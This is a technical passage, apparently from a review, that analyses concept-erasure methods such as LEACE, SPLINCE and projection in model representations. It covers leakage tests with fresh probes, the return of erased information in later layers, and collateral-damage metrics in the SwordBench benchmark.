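The size of the edit also mattered when the rest of the network stayed frozen. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 7B went from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), while removing random directions had no visible effect. SAL deletes the same directions as LEACE, but it uses an orthogonal projection and projects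 to zero, without the constant that LEACE adds. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences, so the missing constant may explain part of the gap.

### What linear guardedness leaves open

Linear guardedness does not mean that every linear classifier performs at chance. If we change the watermark example so that pointed ears appear in 80% of the watermarked images and 20% of the others, the mean difference contains 0.6 of the ears vector, so LEACE subtracts some of the ears vector along with the watermark. The table shows how much of the ears vector each image contains. Before the edit, this amount is 1 for images with pointed ears and 0 for the rest. The last column shows the results for SPLINCE, a method that also protects task information.

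| Image | Share of images | Ears before | Ears after LEACE | Ears after SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Ears only | 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Watermark only | 10% | 0 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

After LEACE, the average amount of ears is 0.5 both with and without the watermark, so the watermark is linearly guarded, and logistic regression cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But a linear classifier that predicts a watermark whenever the amount exceeds 0.5 is right for 80% of the images. Its mistakes lie far from the threshold, where convex losses penalise them heavily, while accuracy counts every mistake equally. Ranking the images by the amount of ears gives an AUC of 0.64, so an AUC above 0.5 after LEACE does not mean that the method failed.

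The constant also affects whether a frozen ear classifier keeps working. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still labels all four kinds of image correctly after LEACE. If LEACE projected to zero instead of to the mean, every amount would be 0.3 lower, and the classifier would miss the ears in all images that have both features.

Nonlinear classifiers can find even more information about the concept. The four amounts after LEACE are all different, so a classifier with several thresholds could identify every watermarked image. SwordBench's two-layer downstream classifiers are also nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

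Retraining the downstream classifier can also bring back part of the bias. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how much more reliably a classifier recognised professions for one gender than for the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the classifier they first tested on the edited representations, but rose to 0.158 after they retrained it.

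Finally, the guarantee applies only to the edited layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used LEACE to erase information about a galaxy's spatial extent, but could decode it again one layer later. SwordBench avoids this problem by editing the backbone's final output.

### Protecting the task

When a concept often accompanies the thing a classifier should recognise, LEACE removes some of the useful information as well. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE, guards the concept and also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly as it was. Among the edits that satisfy both conditions, it makes the smallest change. (Some versions of the paper spell the name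 SPLICE, but it is unrelated to SpLiCE, the dictionary of words.)

In the ears example, with ears as the task, LEACE reduces the covariance between the ears label and the amount of ears from 0.25 to 0.16. SPLINCE restores it to 0.25 by stretching the amounts away from their average by a factor of 0.25/0.16 (about 1.56). The images stay in the same order, so SPLINCE recovers no information. But the two common kinds of image now lie 0.31 from the frozen classifier's threshold instead of 0.20, which would make the classifier less sensitive to noise.

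Holstege and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes identical predictions after either one. In the two-number example, this happens because LEACE and mean-difference projection both keep only multiples of x2 − 0.8·x1. The choice between LEACE, SPLINCE and mean-difference projection therefore matters only if the classifier stays frozen or the retraining penalises large weights. SwordBench's classifiers mostly stay frozen, so the choice could matter there.

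In two text-classification experiments that retrained with such a penalty, SPLINCE did better than LEACE as the correlation between concept and task grew. Holstege and colleagues also removed stereotypes about professions from a frozen Llama 2 7B while protecting factual gender, as in "waitress". A one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 in the original model, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. Preserving the covariance therefore made the model rely on factual gender more than before, which may be a drawback. The evidence on images is only qualitative. When they removed smiling from raw CelebA pixels while protecting glasses, SPLINCE tended to lighten the area around the eyes of people without glasses and darken it for people with them.

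Some correlations are too strong for any of these methods. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, removed the background from representations of Waterbirds, where most training birds appear on their usual background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 56.5% before removal, 27.9% after INLP, 14.6% after R-LACE, and 13.7% after both LEACE and SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues' theorem would predict the tie between LEACE and SPLINCE if the bird classifier was retrained without a strong penalty. Removing the background did not by itself protect the information about birds. When Pont and Garth first trained a transformation to separate the bird information from the background information, accuracy after LEACE was 74.5%.

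### Correcting only the images that need it

Another way to protect clean images is to apply the edit conditionally. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues do this in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), aiming to do less harm to features the task needs. A simple version runs a detector first and edits an image only if its score passes a threshold, so clean images change only when the detector gives a false positive.

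Conditional correction leaves the concept in any image the detector misses. In the two-number example, applying LEACE only when x1 is above zero flags 69% of the images with the concept and 31% of those without it. Half of the mean difference remains, (0.5, 0.4) instead of (1, 0.8). Holstege and colleagues therefore list the method among those that give up linear guardedness to retain more task information. A watermark detector with an AUC of .99 would miss far fewer images, so conditional correction makes more sense for watermarks than for facial attributes that are hard to detect.

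Even with a perfect detector, the result depends on what value the correction assigns. If a projection sets the corrected images' component along the mean difference to zero and leaves clean images unchanged, the class averages generally still differ. Setting that component to the clean images' average instead makes the class averages equal. A nonlinear probe could still recognise the corrected images, because they would all have exactly the same value along that direction.

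### Why SwordBench uses plain projection

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose plain projection because it has nothing to tune. They left out INLP because its number of rounds would need tuning for each direction and task, and its repeated projections may damage related concepts. Belrose and colleagues' results with BERT support the concern about damage.

Their results give less support to their further argument that plain projection is often sufficient on synthetic data. For example, projecting out the SVM direction failed to recover most of the accuracy that CLIP lost to the "husky" watermark. A low SwordBench score can therefore reflect the removal operation as well as the direction, especially for the SVM.

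One of SwordBench's two reasons for omitting LEACE is that LEACE centres and rescales the representations, while researchers often evaluate concept directions on the original ones. But LEACE reverses the rescaling, so the downstream classifier still receives a vector in the original space. The LEACE formula also accepts any direction v in place of δ, with u = C⁻¹v, and then gives the smallest edit that deletes v. SwordBench could therefore have compared the two operations fairly by testing every direction with both.

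The other reason is that 1,000 images are too few to estimate the covariance matrix well. Inverting a poorly estimated matrix does amplify its errors, which could make the edit larger than a plain projection. But the formula for r(h) sends δ to zero for any u with u·δ ≠ 0, so a poor covariance estimate makes the edit larger than necessary without weakening the guarantee, which depends only on the two class averages. Difference-in-means relies on the same averages, and SwordBench includes it.

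Estimating the covariance for LEACE requires no concept labels, so the estimate could use the whole CelebA training set. For smaller collections such as ISIC, one could blend the estimate with the identity matrix, which moves LEACE towards plain projection along the mean difference. The blend would need tuning, but Zaigrajew and colleagues already tune the SVM and logistic regression penalties for each concept. Pont and Garth first reduced their representations to 128 dimensions, leaving 8,256 covariance entries to estimate instead of 295,296, although this discards some information.

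Results on text also suggest that LEACE can be fitted on small samples. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove the source or language from text representations, fitting it on as few as 888 texts. This improved searches for matching documents. In one multilingual test, the share of searches with a correct first result rose from 18% to 83%. LEACE was fitted and tested on the same texts, so these gains may overstate how well it works on new ones. However, performance on unseen benchmarks did not fall, which is some evidence that the edits were not damaging.

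Sample size is therefore a reason for caution with LEACE on ISIC, but not for leaving it out on CelebA, where removing the difference-in-means direction causes a large loss of accuracy. LEACE would remove the same direction with a smaller edit and project to the mean instead of to zero. Running it would show how much of the loss comes from the form of the projection and how much is unavoidable when attributes and sex overlap so heavily.

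## Testing whether the concept can still be recovered

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the images used to compute its class averages. Most other removal methods have no guarantee. Checking whether a concept is gone therefore requires trying to recover it from edited representations of new images, using classifiers trained after the edit.

### Old detectors and fresh probes

Scoring the edited images along the removed direction v cannot reveal a failure, because v has length one and every score is therefore zero:

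v·h̄ = v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0

A random vector, or one fitted to the wrong labels, would pass this check equally well. Every comparison between a marked and an unmarked image is a tie, which by convention gives an AUC of 0.5. SwordBench's formula counts only strict wins, so it would give 0. In practice, rounding errors break the ties, and the software may report almost any value.

Other classifiers trained before the edit are a weak test too, because each reads the concept in only one way. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited the language model Llama-2-7B's representations of short biographies to change the person's gender. One of the edits, activation addition, adds a fixed vector. After this edit, the model favoured words of the new gender in 92.6% of cases, but a fresh probe recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up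 from 78.1% before the edit. Adding the same vector to every biography could not have made gender easier to recover, so the edit probably treated the two groups differently, which made them easier to tell apart.

### Running the test

The test needs three separate sets of images. The first is used to fit the removal, which is then applied unchanged to the other two. The second is used to train a linear probe and choose its penalty, and the third is used to compute the probe's AUC.

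Fitting the removal on all the images before splitting them into training and test sets can bias a probe's AUC, even pushing it below 0.5. LEACE and mean-difference projection make the two class averages equal across all the images, so any difference left in the training set is balanced by an opposite difference in the test set. The probe therefore learns a pattern that is reversed in the test set.

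The test should then be repeated with nonlinear probes. Simai and colleagues train a network with five hidden layers of 128 units three times from different starting weights and report the highest accuracy. Taking the highest makes sense because a probe can fail even when the concept is recoverable, so one success is enough to prove that it is. They are more lenient towards the erasure methods, running each with five random seeds and reporting the seed with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage. Their results therefore show what a method can achieve rather than what it typically does.

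If the edit is made inside the network, the same probes have to be trained on every later layer. Several comparisons help interpret the score at each stage.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probe on unedited representations | How readable the concept was at the start |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | The range of scores that chance produces |
| Removal of a random direction | The effect of deleting a dimension unrelated to the concept |
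| Removal fitted to shuffled labels | The effect of the fitting procedure without a real concept |

Chance accuracy depends on how common the concept is. Only 3.9% of CelebA's test faces have a moustache, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 96.1% of the time. AUC avoids this problem, but it still varies from sample to sample. The ISIC test set has 542 images with a ruler and 230 without, so a useless ruler probe would score between about .455 and .545 in 95% of samples, and a score of .53 after removal would not be evidence of leakage.

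A random direction in 768 dimensions accounts for only 1/768 of the squared mean difference on average, so removing it should leave the probe's score almost unchanged. If removing the concept direction also leaves the score almost unchanged, the removal has accomplished almost nothing. For a method that deletes many dimensions, such as INLP, the control should delete the same number of random dimensions.

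A recipient who knows how the representations were edited may also be able to undo the edit. Simai and colleagues tested this on toxicity, which a newly trained probe predicted from the unedited representations with 86.8% accuracy. The MiMiC edit, which matches the averages and covariances of two groups, lowered accuracy to 71.3%, but inverting the edit raised it to 84.9%. Subtracting a fixed vector is just as easy to undo. A projection has no inverse because it discards the component along v.

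### Signal left by a small sample

Even the right method leaves some of the concept behind if it estimates the direction from too few images. Suppose the 768 entries vary independently with variance 1 within each group, and the true averages of the two groups are 2 units apart. The best linear detector then has an AUC of .92. If we estimate the mean difference from n images per group, the error has an expected squared length of 768 × 2/n and is almost perpendicular to the true difference. With 500 images per group, the error is about 1.75 units long, nearly as long as the true difference. Projecting out the estimated difference then leaves the true averages 1.32 units apart.

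| Images per group | Mean difference left | Best possible AUC on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.88 | .91 |
| 500 | 1.32 | .82 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | .65 |
| 50,000 | 0.17 | .55 |

Real representations vary far more along some directions than others, so the numbers for CLIP could be quite different. But the example shows why the probe should be trained on images that were not used to fit the removal. On the images that were, the remaining difference is exactly zero for any n, so a linear probe trained on them does no better than a constant guess.

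A small sample can cause leakage, and training the probe on a small sample can also hide part of it. In this example, a difference-in-means probe trained on another 500 images per group would reach an AUC of only about .71 after the removal, although .82 is possible.

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project on the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, found this pattern in practice when removing the concept of how pleasant a described situation is. The data were pairs of sentences in which one situation is more pleasant than the other. The researchers split about 13,700 training examples in half and fitted the removal on one half. A new linear classifier trained on that same half stayed at chance after both LEACE and difference-in-means, but when it was trained on the other half, its accuracy rose above 50% for both methods.

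The same experiment illustrates how poorly a direction's detection accuracy predicts the effect of removing it. The logistic regression direction was the most accurate detector, at about 83%, but after its removal a new classifier did as well as if nothing had been removed. Difference-in-means was one of the few directions whose removal greatly reduced the new classifier's accuracy. The concept and model are very different from watermarks in CLIP, but the result is what the theory of linear guardedness would predict.

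### Nonlinear traces

A nonlinear probe can detect a concept that no linear probe can. Suppose a program writes watermarks in white on dark photographs and in black on light ones, and that one entry of the representation is +1 for images with white watermarks, −1 for images with black ones, and 0 for unmarked images. If the two colors are equally common, marked and unmarked images both average 0 on this entry, so LEACE would remove nothing. But a probe with two thresholds would identify every watermarked image, because only unmarked images are at 0.

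Simai and colleagues try to remove such traces with an autoencoder. The encoder e turns a representation x into a code z = e(x) of 512 numbers. The decoder d tries to rebuild x from the code and the concept label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence of any form, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if z and c are independent. The decoder receives the label separately, so the code can omit it. The first term therefore rewards keeping everything except the concept, while the second penalises keeping the concept. A larger λ removes more of the concept but also some of the other information.

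The theory assumes that a representation x is determined by the concept c and some other content U, that U is independent of c, and that different combinations of the two never give the same representation. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code z is independent of c, no other code independent of c can retain more information about x. The guarantee against nonlinear classifiers is less substantial than it sounds, because it follows directly from the condition that z is independent of c, which already means that no classifier can predict c from z. As Simai and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that training will reach this independence.

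The method was tested on representations of text from four language models. On BERT representations of the biographies, a newly trained nonlinear probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". Profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy, compared with 61% for the strongest earlier method at a similar level of leakage. Leakage was higher with LLaMA, at about 63%.

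They also tried to recover the concept from the BERT codes with other kinds of probe. The two dialect columns come from collections of tweets, and the concept is whether the author writes in African-American or Standard American English. All values are accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, mention data | Dialect, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
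| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| RBF-kernel SVM | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the mention data, the network did about 3 points better than a constant guess, while the nearest-neighbour probe, which labels a text by the most similar training texts, did 7 points better. Someone using only the network would have missed more than half of the leakage.

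Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a probe. They computed HSIC on new data, compared it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the labels, and repeated the test on 20 separate samples of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of the 20 tests detected dependence on the concept. With 5,000 tweets per sample, 13 of 20 tests detected it on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data, when chance alone would produce about one. Some dependence on the concept therefore remains, but it is so weak that detecting it takes thousands of examples. A test on ISIC's 772 images could easily miss dependence this weak.

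The method may not work as well on images. Its independence assumption fails for moustaches, which almost never occur without a male face. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made a concept depend more and more strongly on one of three hidden quantities. The probe stayed at chance throughout, but as the dependence grew, the code lost more of that quantity while keeping the other two almost perfectly. Removing moustaches from a code would presumably also remove part of the distinction between men and women.

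A frozen downstream classifier expects a representation in the original space, so it cannot use the 512-number code. One could decode every image's code with the label set to "no watermark", but decoding may bring back some of the concept. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, a newly trained probe recovered the original gender from decoded representations with 63.3% accuracy, down from the original 78.1%, so some of the information remained.

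### Information that returns in later layers

Another risk of editing inside a network is that later layers can rebuild what the edit deleted. Zhang and colleagues measured this most clearly, in an astronomy model with 12 blocks, each containing an attention sub-layer followed by a small network. They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent (how much of its light falls outside a small central region) from the first block's output. This reduced a linear probe's R² from .903 to 0, but after the second block's attention sub-layer, R² was back to .909, compared with .912 in the unedited model.

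Zhang and colleagues probed the average of the 585 vectors that the model uses for each galaxy. Two galaxies can have the same average but differ in how the individual vectors are arranged around it. Attention combines the vectors nonlinearly, so it could plausibly turn a difference in arrangement back into a difference in averages. The information is also highly redundant. A probe on the best of the first block's 12 attention heads reached an R² of .767, and a probe on the other 11 together reached .771.

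The erasure did make redshift, the quantity the model is used to predict, harder to read from the final representation, with R² falling from .918 to .865. Erasing a direction fitted to shuffled labels lowered R² by only .011, so most of the loss was specific to spatial extent. The information about spatial extent that reappeared in the second block evidently did not fully replace what was erased.

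SwordBench edits the backbone's final output, so only the downstream classifier could recover the removed concept. But some of these classifiers have two layers, and the first layer can turn a nonlinear trace of the watermark into a linear one. A linear probe on that layer's hidden units would be an easy way to check for this.

### When a probe relies on the wrong features

The protocol so far treats a probe's success as evidence that the concept is present. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that probes are a poor guide even under ideal conditions. In the paper's setting, some entries of the representation respond only to the concept, others contain only task information, and the concept entries alone perfectly separate images with the concept from images without it. The paper proves that a maximum-margin classifier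 will still use the task entries if they separate the images closest to the boundary, because this widens the margin.

An invented example with two numbers per image shows how this happens. The first number is 1 if the image shows pointed ears and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is positive only if there is a watermark. The four combinations of ears and watermark are equally common.

| Image | Original | After removing the SVM direction |
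|---|---|---|
| Watermark and ears | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Watermark only | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Ears only | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The directions (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) both detect the watermark perfectly, but the SVM returns the second because its margin is 1.41 rather than 1. Projecting out that direction makes an image with both features identical to an image with neither, which destroys the information about ears in half the images. A fresh linear probe still detects the watermark with an AUC of .875. The edit also makes a classifier that uses only the first number depend on the watermark, which it previously ignored. Among images with ears, that number is now 0 with a watermark and 2 without.

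Kumar and colleagues call this last effect mixing, and further rounds of INLP cannot reverse it. Each round can only shrink the representation, and enough rounds can reduce it to zero. In their experiments on three text datasets and one synthetic dataset, INLP removed more task information as the correlation between concept and task grew, until the task classifier was guessing at random. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP made it either less accurate or dependent on the concept.

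This argument is strong against subtracting a detector's weights, as SwordBench does with the SVM and logistic regression, but weaker against subtracting the mean difference. In the example, the averages are (0, 2) with the watermark and (0, −2) without it, so difference-in-means finds the direction (0, 1) and removes the watermark without affecting the ear information. LEACE subtracts a multiple of the same difference, so it also preserves the ear information. Both methods would remove some of it if ears were more common in one group.

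In a leakage test, a new probe can succeed without using the concept. On CelebA, a detector of sex alone would have an AUC of about .80 for moustaches, so even if a removal deleted everything specific to moustaches, a new probe could still reach that score by telling men from women. Training and testing the probe only on men would show whether any other information about moustaches remains.

The .80 counts as leakage if the aim is to hide the attribute from third parties, who can guess it from any available information, but not if the aim is only to stop a visual cue from influencing a classifier. Counterfactual pairs make it easier to test for the cue itself because the marked and unmarked groups contain the same photographs, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the animal. If the edit makes both versions of every photograph identical, no watermark information remains and no probe is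 needed.

### Reactivating an erased concept

To stop an image generator from drawing a concept, developers usually edit its weights and check that the concept no longer appears in its pictures. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding a small signal inside the edited generator brings the concept back.

The recovery test uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original generator. It compares the original generator's activations for matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, and then selects 30 SAE features that responded strongly to the concept before the edit and weakly after it. The test builds a fixed set of vectors from these features' original responses and adds them to the edited generator's activations while it generates new scenes. The control adds vectors built by assigning the same values to randomly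 chosen features.

In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues combined 13 concepts with six erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations were suitable for testing. They counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random features and the difference was significant in a paired test. They tried two rules for choosing where to intervene, which recovered the concept in 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations. Counting the better result for each combination gives 40 recoveries, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted material.

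These numbers are probably too high, since results on the test scenes influenced some design choices. Shi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. For cats erased with UCE, the better rule had brought back cats in 76% of images. In a new test with everything fixed in advance, the intervention succeeded in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for the random features. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it falls short of their 20-point threshold. On a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the corresponding counts for another concept were 11 and 8 of 48, too close to distinguish. The detector can also respond to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

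The test is hard to interpret because the added vectors come from the original generator and contain information about cats. If a cat appears, the edited generator may have retained its knowledge of cats, or the vectors may have supplied what was missing. Vectors for the wrong concept worked in only 4% of images on average, compared with 40% for the right ones under the same rule. This difference does not show which explanation is correct, because only the right vectors contain information about the concept. Those vectors could also produce the concept when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the edited generator retains. Adding the same vectors to a generator that had never been trained on images of cats would help distinguish the two explanations.

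This kind of audit would be uninformative for SwordBench's projections, because adding a multiple of v to an edited representation restores the watermark signal whether or not any of it survived the edit. A newly trained probe adds nothing to the representation, so it can succeed only by using information that is still there.

### What SwordBench leaves unknown

Zaigrajew and colleagues report no test with a probe trained after the removal. For the closest metric, cross-concept robustness, they remove one concept and then score the images along the existing direction of another.

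We therefore don't know whether the directions that restore accuracy on watermarked cats also erase the watermark. LAT's direction fully restores CLIP's accuracy when the training images are paired, but a new probe might still detect the word "husky" in the edited representations. Removing difference-in-means directions on CelebA causes large losses, and we don't know whether it makes the attributes unrecoverable. In theory, linear probes can't recover them from the fitting images, but with 500 images per group, much of the attribute information could remain in the representations of new faces.

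The gap matters most for methods that appear to do little harm. Removing a random direction would also leave accuracy on CelebA almost unchanged, so the SVM's small drop in accuracy there might mean that it removes the attribute precisely or that it removes very little. The Llama-2 experiment and the theory both suggest the second explanation is plausible.

Fitting fresh linear probes would take little computing. The representations are already stored, and CelebA has more than 160,000 training faces, far more than are used to compute the directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues fitted a logistic regression in about 1.2 seconds per concept on a sample of ordinary size. At that speed, fitting one probe for every combination of 39 attributes, 16 methods and three backbones would take about 37 minutes.

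## Measuring overlap between concepts and damage to other information

A newly trained probe measures how much of a concept survives an edit, but not how much other information the edit destroyed. For example, setting every representation to zero would pass every leakage test but also remove all the information a classifier needs. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore report three metrics for side effects. Two compare the directions of different concepts, and the third measures how much accuracy the downstream classifier loses.

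*Maximum similarity* (MS) is the highest cosine between a concept's direction and that of any other concept in the dataset:

MS(v_c) = max over j ≠ c of v_c·v_j

*Cross-concept robustness* (CCR) is the smallest share of a concept's AUC that remains after projecting out any one other concept:

CCR(v_c) = min over j ≠ c of [AUC along v_c after removing v_j] / [AUC along v_c before]

*Collateral damage* (CD) is the downstream accuracy, in percentage points, that the classifier loses on images without concept c when v_c is projected out:

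CD(v_c) = accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal

Ideally, MS is low, CCR is close to 1 and CD is close to 0. Because MS and CCR take the worst case over all other concepts, they tend to look worse when a dataset has more concepts. Each direction can overlap with 38 others on CelebA but only three on ISIC. CD is a net figure, so it can be 0 even if the edit corrects ten predictions and makes ten others wrong.

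### How similarity and robustness are linked

Projecting out v_j changes an image's score along v_c from v_c·h to

v_c·h − (v_c·v_j)(v_j·h)

If the two directions are orthogonal, v_c·v_j is zero and every score stays the same, so the AUC does too and the ratio in CCR is exactly 1. This is true of any two orthogonal vectors, whether or not they represent anything.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report that directions with a lower MS have a higher CCR on CelebA, and that a direction loses detection performance only if it is strongly similar to the one removed. Part of this result follows from the definitions. The data only determine how much the AUC changes when the cosine is not zero, and that change is only loosely related to the cosine. For example, with DINOv2, select-and-project has a lower MS than difference-in-means (.64 against .82) but also a slightly lower CCR (.79 against .82).

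The AUC can also rise. Suppose a watermark still adds (1, 0) to the representation, but pointed ears add (1.2, 1.6), twice as much as in the earlier examples. The two concept directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6.

| Image | Watermark score | After removing ears | Ears score | After removing watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ears only | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.28 |
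| Watermark only | 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | 2.2 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.28 |

At first, an unmarked image with ears scores higher for "watermark" than a marked image without them, so the AUC is .75. Removing the ears direction corrects this and raises the AUC to 1, which gives a CCR of 1.33. The ears score separates the groups perfectly before and after, so its CCR is 1. The two CCRs differ even though the cosine is the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues observed this asymmetry on CelebA as well.

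The asymmetry matters because the CCR of "moustache" measures how well moustache detection survives the removal of other attributes. Someone who wants to remove the moustache concept needs to know how well the detection of other attributes survives. SwordBench computes both when it compares every pair of concepts, but the published averages summarise only the first.

The CCR that corresponds to chance also differs between directions. If removing another concept reduces detection to chance, the ratio is .5 divided by the original AUC, which is .56 for a direction that started at .90 and .89 for one that started at .56. With DINOv2 on CelebA, LAT has an average AUC of .56 and a CCR of .52, so in the worst case its AUC falls to roughly .29, meaning that faces without the attribute usually score higher than faces with it. This reversed ranking contains as much information as one with an AUC of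 .71, but its CCR is lower than it would be at chance.

### What determines the damage

For a linear classifier that separates two classes with the score w·h + b, removing v gives

w·h̄ + b = (w·h + b) − (v·h)(w·v)

The score changes by the image's component along v multiplied by the alignment of v with the task weights w. If either is zero, the prediction cannot change. With more than two classes, w is the difference between the weights of the two classes being compared.

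A prediction changes only when the product is large enough to push the score across zero, so the damage also depends on how many images lie close to the boundary. The ten ImageNet classes are mostly easy to tell apart, and most watermark directions have a CD of exactly 0 on this task. PCA is an exception, with losses of about 9 points for SigLIP. A CD of 0 on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that an edit preserved all other information.

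This formula does not include the similarity between concept directions. The CelebA task is to tell men from women, but "male" is not one of the 39 concepts, so neither MS nor CCR involves the task's direction. A moustache direction could be orthogonal to all 38 other attributes and still point almost exactly along w. The cosine between v and w would be just as quick to compute and should predict CD better.

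Some of SwordBench's classifiers have two layers and therefore no single w. For small edits, the gradient of the score with respect to the representation can replace w. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou et al., 2026) uses such a first-order approximation on a much larger network, the language model that answers questions about an image. It averages the gradient over several images because the estimate from a single image is noisy. The paper's motivation also applies here, since a trained probe shows that a concept can be read from the representation but not that the model uses the same direction.

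Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that a perfect removal should have no effect on images without the concept, but this is too strict for a projection because a classifier can also use the absence of a concept as evidence. For example, it may treat a bare upper lip as a sign that the face is a woman's. An edit that deletes all information about moustaches also deletes this evidence, so some predictions may legitimately change. Only an edit that moves every image to the moustache-free state, such as setting the component to its average over faces without moustaches, could avoid this.

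### Results on CelebA

The table gives averages over the 39 attributes, with CD in percentage points.

| Method | DINOv2 MS | DINOv2 CCR | DINOv2 CD | CLIP MS | CLIP CCR | CLIP CD | SigLIP MS | SigLIP CCR | SigLIP CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | .17 | .97 | 0.02 | .35 | .94 | 0.20 | .32 | .94 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | .30 | .93 | 0.35 | .40 | .89 | 1.23 | .34 | .88 | 1.27 |
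| Select-and-project | .64 | .79 | 0.42 | .24 | .92 | 0.00 | .26 | .94 | 0.03 |
| SAE-AurA | 1.00 | .62 | 0.01 | .94 | .73 | 0.12 | .92 | .73 | 0.04 |
| AurA | .85 | .81 | 0.62 | .78 | .86 | 0.58 | .80 | .85 | 0.24 |
| SAS | .72 | .82 | 3.70 | .61 | .86 | 5.69 | .64 | .85 | 5.70 |
| Difference-in-means | .82 | .82 | 15.3 | .77 | .87 | 17.6 | .79 | .86 | 11.3 |
| PCA | .96 | .60 | 8.26 | .97 | .74 | 49.5 | .98 | .73 | 32.9 |
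| LAT | .96 | .52 | 2.77 | .91 | .61 | 33.9 | .94 | .50 | 25.1 |

With DINOv2, the SVM directions overlap least and do almost no damage. SAE-AurA does equally little damage, while select-and-project loses 0.42 points, possibly because the sparse autoencoder for DINOv2 is the least accurate of the three. With CLIP, select-and-project has the lowest MS and does no measurable damage, while the SVM loses 0.20 points. The results with SigLIP are similar, except that SAE-AurA comes close to select-and-project and the SVM loses 0.32 points.

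Zaigrajew and colleagues emphasise that the SVM does not reach zero damage and often trails the sparse-autoencoder methods. This holds for CLIP and SigLIP, but the gap is small in practice. CelebA has about 19,190 test faces without a moustache, so a CD of 0.20, the SVM's average with CLIP, would mean 38 more mistakes among them. A CD of 17.6, the average for difference-in-means with CLIP, would mean almost 3,400. The SVM's averages are uncertain (0.20 ± 0.21 for CLIP and 0.32 ± 0.37 for SigLIP), which suggests that a few attributes account for most of the damage.

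The formula for the damage suggests why difference-in-means does so much of it. Its vectors for attributes tied to one sex probably point partly in the same direction as the classifier's weights. SwordBench also projects to zero instead of to the mean, which may add to the damage.

PCA is a more extreme case, with nearly identical directions for different attributes. This is presumably because the largest source of variation among faces hardly depends on which attribute the researchers used to select them. Removing this shared direction lowers the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 49.5 points, to at most 50.5% on average, so the direction seems to contain most of the information the classifier uses to tell men from women.

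Neither MS nor CCR predicts these losses well. AurA and difference-in-means are almost equal on both metrics, and their average AUCs differ by at most .01, but difference-in-means does about 25 times as much damage with DINOv2, 30 times with CLIP and 47 times with SigLIP. SAE-AurA has some of the worst MS and CCR values but some of the lowest damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues introduced CCR as an early estimate of collateral damage, but they too conclude that the metrics computed from the vectors do not predict the effects of removal.

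AurA's MS is high partly because all its weights are zero or positive. The cosine between two AurA directions therefore cannot be negative, and even directions for unrelated concepts have some similarity.

### Results on ISIC

On the skin images, the averages cover only four artifacts. The table gives CD with a margin of two standard errors.

| Method | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 1.55 ± 2.26 | 4.14 ± 3.63 | 1.67 ± 2.31 |
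| Select-and-project | 0.72 ± 2.03 | 1.95 ± 1.56 | 0.62 ± 1.34 |
| SAE-AurA | 1.23 ± 1.47 | 3.73 ± 4.71 | 0.43 ± 4.28 |
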